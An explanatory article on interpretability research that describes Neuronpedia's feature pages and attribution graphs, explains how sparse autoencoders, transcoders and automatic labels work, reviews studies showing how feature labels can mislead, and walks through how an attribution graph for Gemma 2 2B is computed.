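# Neuronpedia, feature dashboards and attribution graphs as evidence in interpretability research

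## Features, circuits and the websites that display them

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts. For language models, much of this work now relies on two kinds of web page. A feature page collects evidence about one internal component of a model: the texts on which it is most active, the words it makes more likely, and a short label. An attribution graph is a diagram of how such components lead from the words of a single prompt to the model's next word. Neuronpedia, a free and open-source website, hosts both. Since May 2025, anyone with a browser has been able to make an attribution graph there and share it as a link.

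Suppose someone sends a reader such a link as proof that a model "reasons through Texas" when it completes the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The menus on Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* page list the model (Gemma 2 2B, a small model whose weights Google DeepMind has published), a set of features and the prompt. Below them is the graph, a web of dots and lines. The sender has grouped some of the dots, and one group is named "Texas". What the link shows about the model depends first on what the dots are.

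### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Dallas" is one token, while "nappies" can take three ("n", "app", "ies"). The Dallas prompt has eleven, counting the colon and a hidden marker for the start of the text. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The numbers at any point in this process are the model's activations. Between two layers of Gemma 2 2B, the activations at the token "Dallas" are a list of 2,304 numbers, and nobody can recognize "a city in Texas" by looking at them.

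Each layer has two parts. One of them, attention, moves information from one token to another. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) gives an example from a small Qwen model and a text that repeats the species name "Glenea anticepunctata". One attention head (a layer has several, side by side) connects each piece of the name to whatever followed that piece last time, which is what the model needs to finish the name again. In the Dallas prompt, attention has to carry information about Dallas forward to the word "is", because the model produces its answer there.

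The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, works on each token separately and combines the information that has arrived at it. If "ice" and "cream" are both present, an MLP layer can make "sundae" more likely than either word alone would. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. For the Dallas prompt, "Austin" has the highest logit.

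Neurons, the individual units inside an MLP layer, are the obvious parts of a model to examine, but most are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A neuron might be active on the letter c in the middle of a word and also on the names of towns near Berlin. A catalogue of neurons therefore explains much less about the model than it would if each neuron stood for one concept. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give the usual explanation, that models probably have to represent many more concepts than they have neurons. They also note that a neuron's value is often nonzero, which makes it hard to say when the neuron is "on".

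### Features and the networks that find them

Researchers therefore mostly work with features. A feature is a direction in the activations (a fixed pattern across many activation values) that is active on few inputs and often matches a concept people recognise. One feature on Neuronpedia is labelled "references to documentation and user guides". The tokens it promotes most are variants of "documentation", "docs" and "doc", and it is active on 0.208% of tokens, or about one in 480.

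Features do not come ready-made with the model. Someone has to train a second, auxiliary network to find them, and the most common kind is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It takes the activations h at one place in the model and computes

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

h′ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line turns the activations into a much longer list z, in which each entry is the strength of one feature. The function f ensures that no entry is negative. The second line uses that list to compute h′, an estimate of the original activations h. Training adjusts the weights W and b so that h′ is close to h while nearly all entries of z are zero. According to Hanna and colleagues, z is often 32 or more times as long as h, which encourages each feature to stand for one thing. One SAE that Lin and Chanin list for the model Qwen 3 8B has about 65,000 features, of which about 80 are active at a time.

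A feature therefore depends on the auxiliary network as well as the model. Hanna and colleagues note that the network's design and where it is attached affect which features appear. "Gemma's Texas feature" is shorthand for a Texas feature in one particular set of features, and another set may divide the same activations differently.

An SAE describes what is present at one point in the model, while a transcoder describes what an MLP layer does by reading the layer's input and approximating its output, also through a sparse list of features. A transcoder feature might activate on information about Dallas and output information about Texas. A per-layer transcoder approximates only one MLP layer, whereas a cross-layer transcoder reads the input of one MLP layer but contributes to the output of that layer and all later ones. The approximation of layer 10, for example, is the sum of contributions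 from layers 1 to 10. If a model adds to the same Texas direction in ten consecutive layers, per-layer transcoders may need ten Texas features where a cross-layer transcoder could need only one. Circuits made with cross-layer transcoders are sparser for this reason, but Hanna and colleagues warn that these transcoders are harder to train. The Dallas graph uses a per-layer set.

### Feature claims and circuit claims

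A circuit is a set of features together with their effects on one another and on the output. Hanna and colleagues draw one for a prompt that begins "The keys on the cabinet", where the verb must agree with "keys" rather than the nearer noun. One of the features they display appears to be active at the end of plural subjects.

A feature claim, such as "this feature stands for Texas", is about what one feature represents. A circuit claim describes how features combine to produce an output, for example that on a particular prompt, a Dallas feature activates a Texas feature, and the Texas feature and a feature for capitals together raise the logit of "Austin".

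A circuit claim does not follow from a feature claim. Hanna and colleagues point out that many of the features active on a prompt make no difference to the output. What a model does also usually depends on features in many layers, while a single SAE covers only one place in the model. A Texas feature could be active on the Dallas prompt, and its page could be entirely convincing, even if the model got from Dallas to Austin by some other path, perhaps because the two cities often appear together in text. Circuit claims do depend on feature claims, however. If the group that the sender named "Texas" responds to large southern cities in general, the claim that the model "reasons through Texas" would be wrong even if every arrow in the graph were correct.

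The LessWrong discussion *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* makes the same distinction using the terms "variable" and "algorithm" interpretability. It cautions against expecting a tool for finding variables to reveal much about how the model computes them.

### From neuron browsers to Neuronpedia

The first of these websites displayed individual neurons rather than circuits. In 2020 OpenAI opened Microscope, a public collection of images for the neurons of several vision models. Many are synthetic pictures that make a given neuron as active as possible. This method works badly for language because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed gradually. When the researcher Neel Nanda built Neuroscope for language models in 2022, he gave each neuron a page of the real texts on which it was most active. Judging by its page, one neuron in a one-layer model appears to respond to the word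 "the" after "love" in what look like comments on craft blogs.

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference site for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, using data from Neuroscope and code and data from OpenAI. It soon became a game in which players wrote explanations of neurons and a language model scored them. Each score cost about 24 cents, which Lin at first paid himself. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players wrote more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Early players also told him that neurons were probably the wrong unit to explain.

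In early 2024 Lin closed the game and, with the researcher Joseph Bloom setting the direction, refocused the site on SAE features. The page layout came from dashboards Anthropic had published for its own features, which Callum McDougall rebuilt as an open-source tool. Neuronpedia adopted that tool and added a box where visitors could test a feature on their own text. Every feature also got a fixed address made up of the model, the SAE and a number, as Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* guide explains, so an author could link to one feature out of millions when citing it.

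When Lin made the code public on 31 March 2025, the site held more than 60 million features and similar items from 11 models, with over 50 million explanations. Language models had written most of the explanations because there were too many items for human players to explain.

### The release of May 2025

Four days earlier, on 27 March 2025, Anthropic had published two papers on attribution graphs, by a team that included Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. The papers were web pages with interactive diagrams rather than PDFs, which the programmer Simon Willison welcomed on his weblog. But much of the evidence concerned Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are not public, so outsiders could explore the diagrams but not make new ones for that model.

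Hanna and colleagues write that finding a circuit requires breaking the activations into features, working out which features matter for the output, drawing and annotating the result, and then changing features in the running model to test the interpretation. They report that plenty of software existed for training the auxiliary networks, but only one library covered the later steps, and it lacked interactive annotation. There was no public version of Anthropic's algorithm, and earlier tools also required a whole dataset of prompts and a chosen measure of success.

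The open-source library circuit-tracer needs only one prompt. Its developers tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open-source work had stopped at 2 billion. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it in the Anthropic Fellows program, mentored by Ameisen and Lindsey. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the release on 29 May, together with a no-code version on Neuronpedia. Lin and science lead Curt Tigges led the work on that version at Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia. With the release, users could generate, annotate and share graphs, and change feature values to see how the output changed.

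Two weeks later, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) reported that people had already generated almost 5,000 graphs, each ready a few seconds after a click. At the time, the website could generate graphs for only one model, Gemma 2 2B. In August, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced support for a second model, Qwen3-4B, and a way to steer features directly from the graph. The same post introduced a joint report on the method by five organisations, including Google DeepMind and Goodfire.

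### What Neuronpedia offers now

The largest addition since then came from Google DeepMind in December 2025. Gemma Scope 2 is a collection of SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* announcement, the project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. In January, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that Neuronpedia users could search over 64 million Gemma Scope 2 features across ten models, though some feature pages and labels had not yet been added. The post also presented a demonstration, made with Anthropic, of how a chat model drifts away from its usual assistant character, and a collaboration with the research infrastructure project NDIF through which several of the site's models use NDIF's nnsight software.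 An update to circuit-tracer at the same time added support for attribution graphs on Gemma 3.

By late 2026, Neuronpedia's home page listed about forty models, from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and more than five terabytes of data. Visitors can search features by label or by running their own text, steer a model with a feature, and download nearly everything. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* also lists 8.6 million MLP neurons in 10 models and more than 36,000 attention heads in 37. All the language models on the home page have public weights. Visitors cannot use the site to check claims about the internals of Claude or GPT-6, except through the Claude 3.5 Haiku graphs that Anthropic supplied.

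Fewer models are available for circuit claims, because an attribution graph needs transcoders for every layer and many models on the site have an SAE at only one layer. The software notes for *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) list transcoder sets for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, five sizes of Qwen 3, the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss and the Gemma 3 family up to 27 billion parameters. Llama 3.3 70B has a feature set on Neuronpedia but is not on this list.

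Most of the tools Neuronpedia added in 2026 also help more with questions about what a model represents than with how it computes. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders turn activations into English sentences, and Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, warn users that the sentences can be made up. The Jacobian lens, added in July, lists concepts that the model represents at each token but has not written. For circuits, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, introduced graphs with separate nodes for attention. These graphs are the work of the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University and are available for one small Qwen model. The most recent post on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, from 15 October 2026, covers an improved Jacobian lens and a project with the MIT Media Lab.

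Neuronpedia's listed supporters include Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Manifund and Anthropic. Anthropic thus helps pay for the site where most people see attribution graphs. It also invented the method and mentored the developers of the standard software for making the graphs. The code and data are open, so outsiders can run the whole system without Anthropic or Decode. Neuronpedia has also outlasted at least one company's own site. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B with its own browser and programming interface, but retired both in February 2026, according to a note on its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. The feature pages for that SAE are still on Neuronpedia.

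## Reading a feature page and testing its label

Pointing at a dot in the Dallas graph brings up that feature's page. The sender presumably read several such pages before naming a group of dots "Texas".

To make the pages, someone runs the model and its auxiliary network over millions of tokens of text and records how active every feature is on each token. Several panels are views of this one recording, so a peculiarity in the text will affect all of them, even though they can look like independent evidence.

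### The panels

The most prominent panel shows the top-activating examples, short passages where the feature reached its highest values. If they all mention Texas, a reader can conclude that the feature is very active mostly on text about Texas, at least in that dataset. The reader can't conclude that the feature is active whenever Texas comes up, because the panel leaves out any passages about Texas where the feature stayed at zero. The examples also cover very little of the feature's activity. In a dataset of ten million tokens, a feature active on 0.2% of tokens is active in 20,000 places. Twenty top examples would show a thousandth of those, and only the ones where the feature was most active.

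Some feature pages also show examples with weaker activations. In *Circuit Tracing*, one of Anthropic's two papers on attribution graphs, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) include passages at activation levels from the maximum down to zero, and note that weak activations are often polysemantic. One feature in their graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport is more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name. Someone who read only its top examples would have no reason to connect it with basketball.

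Neuron pages are more complicated. SAE and transcoder features are never negative, so their strongest activations all lie at one end. In many recent models, a neuron multiplies two internal values that can each be positive or negative, so a positive activation can come from two positive values or two negative ones. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) describes a neuron in the last layer of OLMo 7B whose top examples have no obvious pattern when both values are positive. When both are negative, which happens 17% of the time, its strongest activations come where "again" is a likely next word, such as after "once". A page that ranked all the positive activations together would not show this pattern.

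Activation density is the share of tokens on which a feature is active. It helps check how broad the feature's label can be. For example, a feature that is active on one token in 100,000 cannot be responding to every comma. But density also depends on the text. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran Gemma 2 9B with SAEs of 131,000 features over ten million tokens of web text, cut into pieces of 256 tokens. On average, 15% of the features in a layer were never active. That share was 5% with pieces of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAEs, and 1% with text closer to the training data, even in short pieces.

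The lists of promoted and suppressed tokens do not come from any text. Each feature has an output direction d, which is its column of W_dec. Multiplying d by the model's unembedding matrix W_U, the matrix that converts final activations into logits, gives one number for every token in the vocabulary:

logit effects = W_U d

The page lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores for the feature's direct effect on the output. These lists are evidence of which words the feature directly makes more likely, but the calculation leaves out its effects through later layers. As Ameisen and colleagues point out, the lists are usually more meaningful for features in later layers. A Texas feature in an early layer could help to produce "Austin" entirely through other features, and its promoted tokens might look like noise.

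The test box is the only panel where the reader chooses the text, and it shows how active the feature is on each token. When Neuronpedia's developers presented it in 2024, they warned that top examples can mislead and called live testing crucial for checking an interpretation.

The automatic label appears at the top left, sometimes with a score out of 100. Visitors can vote on labels and add their own, as Neuronpedia's guide explains. A language model writes the automatic label from part of what the other panels show, so the label adds no evidence to the page.

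### How language models write and score labels

Automatic labeling began with neurons. In 2023 a team at OpenAI that included Steven Bills had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. GPT-4 first read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation. Then, given only the explanation, it guessed how active the neuron would be on each token of a passage. The score measured how well the guesses correlated with the real activations. Most explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and the team found most of those neurons uninteresting.

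The team also warned that such an explanation describes a correlation, so even one with a high score could fail on unusual text. The explanation also covers only what a neuron responds to, not the neuron's effects. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops might make a capital letter more likely next, or it might help count the sentences.

Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features by guessing a value for every token costs $3,600 or more, even with the open model Llama 70B. They proposed an easier task because a feature is inactive on nearly all text, so a label is mainly useful if it separates the passages where the feature is active from those where it is not. In detection scoring, a language model reads the label and some passages, and decides for each passage whether the feature is active anywhere in it. Fuzzing is similar, but some tokens in each passage are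 marked, and the model decides whether the marks are on the tokens where the feature is active. Either method costs less than $700 for 100,000 features.

It helps to have both scores. Suppose a feature labelled "the word bank" is active on that word only in passages about rivers. The label will do well on fuzzing, since the marks are on the word "bank", but worse on detection, since passages about money that contain the word will also fit the label. When people rated 81 labels, fuzzing scores correlated best with their ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.59 for detection.

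Typical scores are moderate. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, which it describes as similar to earlier results. On an even mix of active and inactive passages, random guessing would score 0.5.

Even a high score can be misleading, because the scoring set can have a much larger share of active passages than ordinary text does. Paulo and colleagues test a label on 100 passages where the feature is active and 100 where it is inactive. If a feature is active in one ordinary passage out of 1,000, and its label gives the right answer 90% of the time on both kinds, the label scores 0.90. But in 100,000 ordinary passages, the label would fit 90 of the 100 active ones and 9,990 of the 99,900 inactive ones, so the feature would be inactive in more than 99% of the passages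 that fit the label. A feature with the label "Texas" and a score of 0.90 could therefore stand for something much narrower than Texas.

Labels also depend on which examples the labelling model is given. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from top examples alone were concise and good at ruling out inactive passages, but often failed on passages where the feature was weakly active. Labels written from the whole range of activations covered more cases, though some were too vague to be useful. If the scoring set also consists only of top examples, as has often been the case, the score does not reflect failures on weakly active passages.

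Neuronpedia's own labelling method, from June 2025, uses a feature's strongest activations. According to Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* page, the labelling model is given 24 tokens around each activation peak, the peak token and the ten tokens that the feature promotes most. Lin explains that it is also given the tokens that came immediately after the peaks. If those share a pattern, the model should answer "say" followed by the pattern. For one feature, Neuronpedia's previous method had produced "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the labelling model. The new method produced "say 8", because the next token was "8" every time. Another feature's label changed from a mixture of locations, political words and code to "cities", because its promoted tokens were all cities.

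Lin ran the method on layers 16 to 25 of the Gemma 2 2B transcoders. Its labels, which are short enough to read in a crowded diagram, became the default in attribution graphs. Lin acknowledged that the method might miss subtle patterns across longer texts, though he had not yet found a case. A different problem is that the label "Say 8" depends entirely on what came next in a few top examples, since the feature's promoted tokens had nothing to do with the number 8.

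The label also depends on which model writes it. For one early Gemma feature, Neuronpedia lists two labels made with this method, "con" from Gemini 2.0 Flash and "science/tech" from GPT-4.1 nano. Both fit the passage shown beside them, which contains the words "non-consecutively included" and appears to come from a medical study. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues described a model trained only on Python code. Existing methods gave labels such as "snippets of code", while a method they wrote for Python gave labels such as "for loop and its iterable". They also had to simplify the dataset, because the original examples were full of words the model had never learned, and the top activations made no sense.

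Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but found human labels generally more reliable. People also make mistakes when they read top examples, though, and experienced researchers made two of the best-documented ones.

### Patterns that change with the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. They gave it about 625,000 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For each collection, they found the ten sentences that most activated a neuron in the last layer.

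Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 was most active on those about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, its top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as the Battle of Britain. In the novels, its top sentences described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A reader who saw only one of these lists would have labeled the neuron with confidence.

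To find out how common this was, the researchers mixed top-ten lists with random sets of ten sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing which kind it was. For 25 randomly chosen neurons, both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists and 14% of the random sets. The patterns in the top examples were therefore mostly real, but they varied between collections. Each neuron had on average 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

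The researchers trace this to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar meanings have similar activations, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of activation space. The sentences in a collection that lie furthest in some direction therefore tend to be close together and resemble one another. A different collection has different sentences at its edge. Annotators also contributed, with some finding nearly three times as many patterns per list as others.

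These numbers do not apply directly to feature pages, because the study examined neurons rather than sparse features, and activations for whole sentences rather than single tokens. But annotators also found patterns in 82% of the lists of top examples for randomly chosen directions. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction stands for one thing in the model. Training an SAE is supposed to find better directions than random ones, but the list of examples cannot confirm that it has. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

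### The feature for 6 + 9

A label can be wrong even when the examples are representative. Ameisen and colleagues found this when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, on prompts such as "calc: 36+59=". From dataset examples, they took one feature to mean that the sum ends in 5, because of the text that followed the places where it activated.

Addition is a rare case where researchers can check every possibility. They ran all 10,000 prompts with two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activations on a square grid, with one number along each side. A feature for sums that end in 5 would form diagonal stripes, because the sum is the same along a diagonal, and would fill 1,000 of the 10,000 squares. This feature was active only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, a condition met by 200 squares, which form a regular pattern of separate dots. It was not active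 for 47 and 38, even though their sum also ends in 5.

The list of promoted tokens would not have exposed the mistake. Features for 6 + 9 directly promote numbers that end in 5, because the sum is 15. The examples and the promoted tokens are therefore consistent with both the wrong label and the right one.

The distinction matters for a circuit claim, because a model cannot get from two separate digits to a general "sum is 5" feature in one step. Let p(a, b) be the feature's value before the function f sets negative values to zero. If the feature only adds up contributions from each digit and a constant, then

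p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

If a feature adds a separate contribution from each digit and is active when the total is positive, it cannot respond only to pairs that sum to 5. It would have to be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both totals would be positive. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same digits in the same positions, so their two totals add up to the same positive amount. At least one of them must therefore be positive, and the feature would also be active on a pair that doesn't sum to 5. The model needs an intermediate step, which features such as 6 + 9 provide by responding to particular pairs of digits. If one of these features were labeled with the sum instead of the pair, a graph would seem to reach the last digit of the answer one step too early.

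Ameisen and colleagues report numerous errors of this sort, including features that seemed to respond to only a few numbers because those numbers were common in the dataset. They ask how much worse the errors must be for behavior like refusals, where a model can have dozens of slightly different features and nobody can plot every case. Neuronpedia's "say 8" label relies on the same kind of evidence that misled them. The feature may well predict an 8, but it might also respond to some situation that an 8 happened to follow in the texts behind the label.

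### Interpretable features from untrained models

A label can also be correct without revealing anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. One version was the model before training. For another, they replaced every weight matrix in the trained model with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. As a control, they fed the trained model new random numbers for every token, even when a word repeated.

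The researchers used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 features from each SAE, then scored the labels by fuzzing. For the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored more clearly above the random one.

Random weights can produce this result because much of the structure is already in the text. Most words are rare, and a network with random weights still gives "file" similar activations each time the word appears. An SAE can learn a feature for those activations, and the label "the word file" is then accurate and scores well. Heap and colleagues present small simulations in which random networks preserve or even strengthen such structure, but they leave open which effect matters more in full-sized models.

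A different measure did separate the models. For each feature, Heap and colleagues took the share p_t of its total activation that fell on each token t in its top examples, and calculated the entropy

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

The entropy is zero if the feature is active on only one token and grows as its activity spreads over more of them. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features there are more abstract. In the random models, it was mostly lower and did not rise in the same way.

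Two years earlier, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had tried a similar check in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights and found many features for single tokens, but could make little sense of the others. Their scores did differ between the trained model and the random one. An SAE researcher who replied to Heap and colleagues online argued that their averages were similar because single-token features are the easiest to label. He added that trained models have features with no equivalent in random ones, such as features that track position in a text.

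Heap and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not imply that SAEs fail to find meaningful features in trained models. It does mean that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation, so anyone who relies on one should compare it with the average from a random model. For a single feature, the question is whether a random network could also have produced it. A random network could plausibly produce a feature that is active only on the token "Texas", but one that is active on "Houston", "the Alamo" and "Lone Star State" would be very hard to get without training.

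Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model, Gemma 2 2B, and randomized parts of the SAE. In their most successful variant, each feature's output direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that starting direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Labels for these features scored 0.88 on a detection-style test, against 0.90 for an ordinary SAE.

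That constraint still left training plenty of room to find useful directions. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can also reach 0.6 with some unrelated direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The researchers also tried fixing the encoder weights, which largely determine when each feature is active, at random values. Only about 30% of those features scored above 0.7, but that is still a lot of interpretable features for an SAE that could learn only its activation thresholds and output directions.

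Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, but their experiment with artificial data also raises doubts about SAEs themselves. They generated activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of SAE on them. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, even though the SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%. Real activations differ from this artificial data, in which features occur independently. But if real SAEs behave similarly, a rare concept may have no feature of its own, and a feature page with a plausible label may describe a mixture of concepts.

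### Tests for a label

Most of these errors show up in fairly simple tests, and it makes sense to start with the easiest. Suppose one of the features in the sender's group is labeled "Texas".

A reader can start with the lower activation ranges, because the page may already show examples from them. The relevant examples are those with activations near the value the feature reached on the Dallas prompt. If the feature peaks at 40 in the dataset but reached only 6 on the prompt, its top examples are weak evidence of what it was doing there. Passages where it activates at around 6 might also be about Texas, or they might be about cities or have no clear topic.

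A tester can next run the model and its SAE or transcoder over a different kind of text, such as fiction or chat logs instead of web pages, and collect new top examples. If these have a different theme, the label needs to change or become more specific. This test would have immediately revealed the error with BERT's neuron 221.

The tester can then look for counterexamples to the label by writing new texts, for which the test box is enough. Some should be about Texas without using the word, or should mention it in Spanish. Others should resemble the original examples but concern somewhere else, such as Phoenix, Oklahoma, or the town of Austin in Minnesota. OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4's explanations of neurons improved when it thought of possible counterexamples and then revised the explanations after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Such tests can also show that a label is too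 broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve, although many features had seemed to mean "say during".

When the subject is small enough, plotting the feature's activation across all of it is better than looking at a handful of examples. Addition is the obvious case, but this would also work for the Dallas prompt. Five cities from each of the fifty states make 250 prompts, and a chart of the feature's activation on all of them would show whether it responds to Texas or to large southern cities in general. The chart would describe the feature only on prompts of that form, but the sender's claim is about those prompts.

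The last test is the feature's effect on output. A tester raises the feature's value while the model is running, which is known as steering, and reads what the model writes. Paulo and colleagues turned this into a score. A language model reads text from the steered model and text from the normal one, and the score is how much more probable the label becomes after the steered text:

S = average of [log p(label | steered text) − log p(label | normal text)]

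They compare features at the same steering strength, because a strong enough push on any feature can make the output trivially easy to describe. One feature in Gemma 2 9B had a detection score of only 0.6, but strengthening the feature made the model write words associated with reputation. Across features, scores based on examples had a slight negative correlation with scores based on steering effects, so some features that seem uninterpretable from their examples are easy to describe by their effects.

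Paulo and colleagues also found that features from a trained SAE scored higher on this test than features from a random one, which is encouraging, but effects on output are still not a sufficient test. Korznikov and colleagues used a benchmark in which a successful edit makes a model place Paris in Japan while still writing that Parisians speak French. Their partly random SAEs scored 0.73 on it, against 0.72 for ordinary ones. Steering alone would probably not have corrected the label on the 6 + 9 feature, because raising that feature should make numbers ending in 5 more likely, as would raising a feature for sums ending in 5.

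## Computing an attribution graph

A well-tested label for a Texas feature does not show whether the feature contributed to the answer "Austin". An attribution graph addresses that question for a single prompt by calculating how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. The calculation is exact, but only for a modified copy of the model that the software builds for that prompt. How much the graph reveals about the original model depends on how similar the two are.

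### Choosing transcoders and running the prompt

Someone making a graph first chooses a model and a set of transcoders. Only features from that set can appear in the graph. For Gemma 2 2B, Hanna and colleagues list one per-layer set, from Google DeepMind, and two cross-layer sets with 426,000 and 2.5 million features. Most people use an existing set because training one takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer set of two million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, and that a set of five million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take over 3,800 hours.

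At layer ℓ, a cross-layer transcoder computes

a(ℓ) = f(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

The first line turns the activations x(ℓ) into feature strengths a(ℓ), as in an SAE. Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU for the function f, which sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The sum in the second line gives ŷ(ℓ), an estimate of the MLP layer's true output y(ℓ). A per-layer transcoder has only the last term of this sum. Many transcoders also add a constant to each line, as in the SAE equations.

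The software then runs the prompt through the original model and records what every layer did, including which features were active. In Anthropic's largest sets, an average of 88 features were active per token for an 18-layer research model, and 235 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The estimates had a normalized error of about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku.

### The local replacement model

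Replacing every MLP layer's output with the estimate ŷ(ℓ) gives a replacement model, which can run on any text. But an error in one layer changes the input to the next, so errors build up. Ameisen and colleagues measured how often the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's. With ten million features, their largest set for the 18-layer model, the two matched about half the time. The test was harder than ordinary text because it included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Still, a model that often gives a different answer is a poor basis for explaining the original's answers.

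For a single prompt, the software can do better by building a local replacement model. It adds an error term to each estimate, at every layer and token:

error(ℓ) = y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ)

If the true output in some direction is 5.0 and the transcoder's estimate is 4.2, the error term is 0.8. The software treats this error as a constant. With the error terms included, every layer's output exactly matches the original run, so the final probabilities are identical.

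The software also freezes the attention pattern and the normalization divisors at their values from the original run. The attention pattern is the set of weights that determine how much each token takes from each earlier token. These weights depend on the activations in a complicated way, but once they are fixed, attention only multiplies and adds. The normalization divisors measure the overall size of the activations, and the model divides its activations by them before each part of a layer.

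Suppose, for example, that the activations were two numbers, 3 and 4, each from a different feature, and the model divided them by their combined length, √(3² + 4²) = 5. The results would be 0.6 and 0.8. Without the second feature, the length would be 3 and the first result would rise to 1.0, so the first feature's contribution depends on the second. If the divisor is fixed at 5, the first feature contributes 0.6 whatever the second feature's value.

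The MLP layers are the remaining obstacle because their neurons combine inputs nonlinearly. Transcoders avoid this problem by replacing the neurons with features that each add up their inputs and then apply the function f. The sum before f is applied is the feature's pre-activation. In the local replacement model, this sum is made up of contributions from earlier parts of the model, so the amount each part contributes is well defined.

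That answer is exact only for the local replacement model. The original model has neurons instead of transcoder features, and it would recalculate its attention patterns and divisors if any of its activations changed. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, such as a straight line that touches a curve at one point. The line matches the curve at that point, which corresponds to the prompt, but can diverge from it quickly on either side.

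### Nodes and edges

A standard attribution graph has four types of node:

| Node | What it stands for | Edges in | Edges out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The numbers the model starts with for one token of the prompt | No | Yes |
| Feature | One feature that is active at one token | Yes | Yes |
| Error | What the transcoders missed at one layer and token | No | Yes |
| Output | One possible next token | Yes | No |

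A feature that is active at two tokens has two nodes. In the version of the Dallas graph that Hanna and colleagues link to, the web address identifies each feature node by its layer, feature number and position. The node 20_15589_9 is feature 15,589 in layer 20 at the word "Dallas", and 20_15589_10 is the same feature at "is". The "Texas" group in that graph has six nodes from layers 4 to 20, all of them at "Dallas", so the group can influence "Austin" only through attention.

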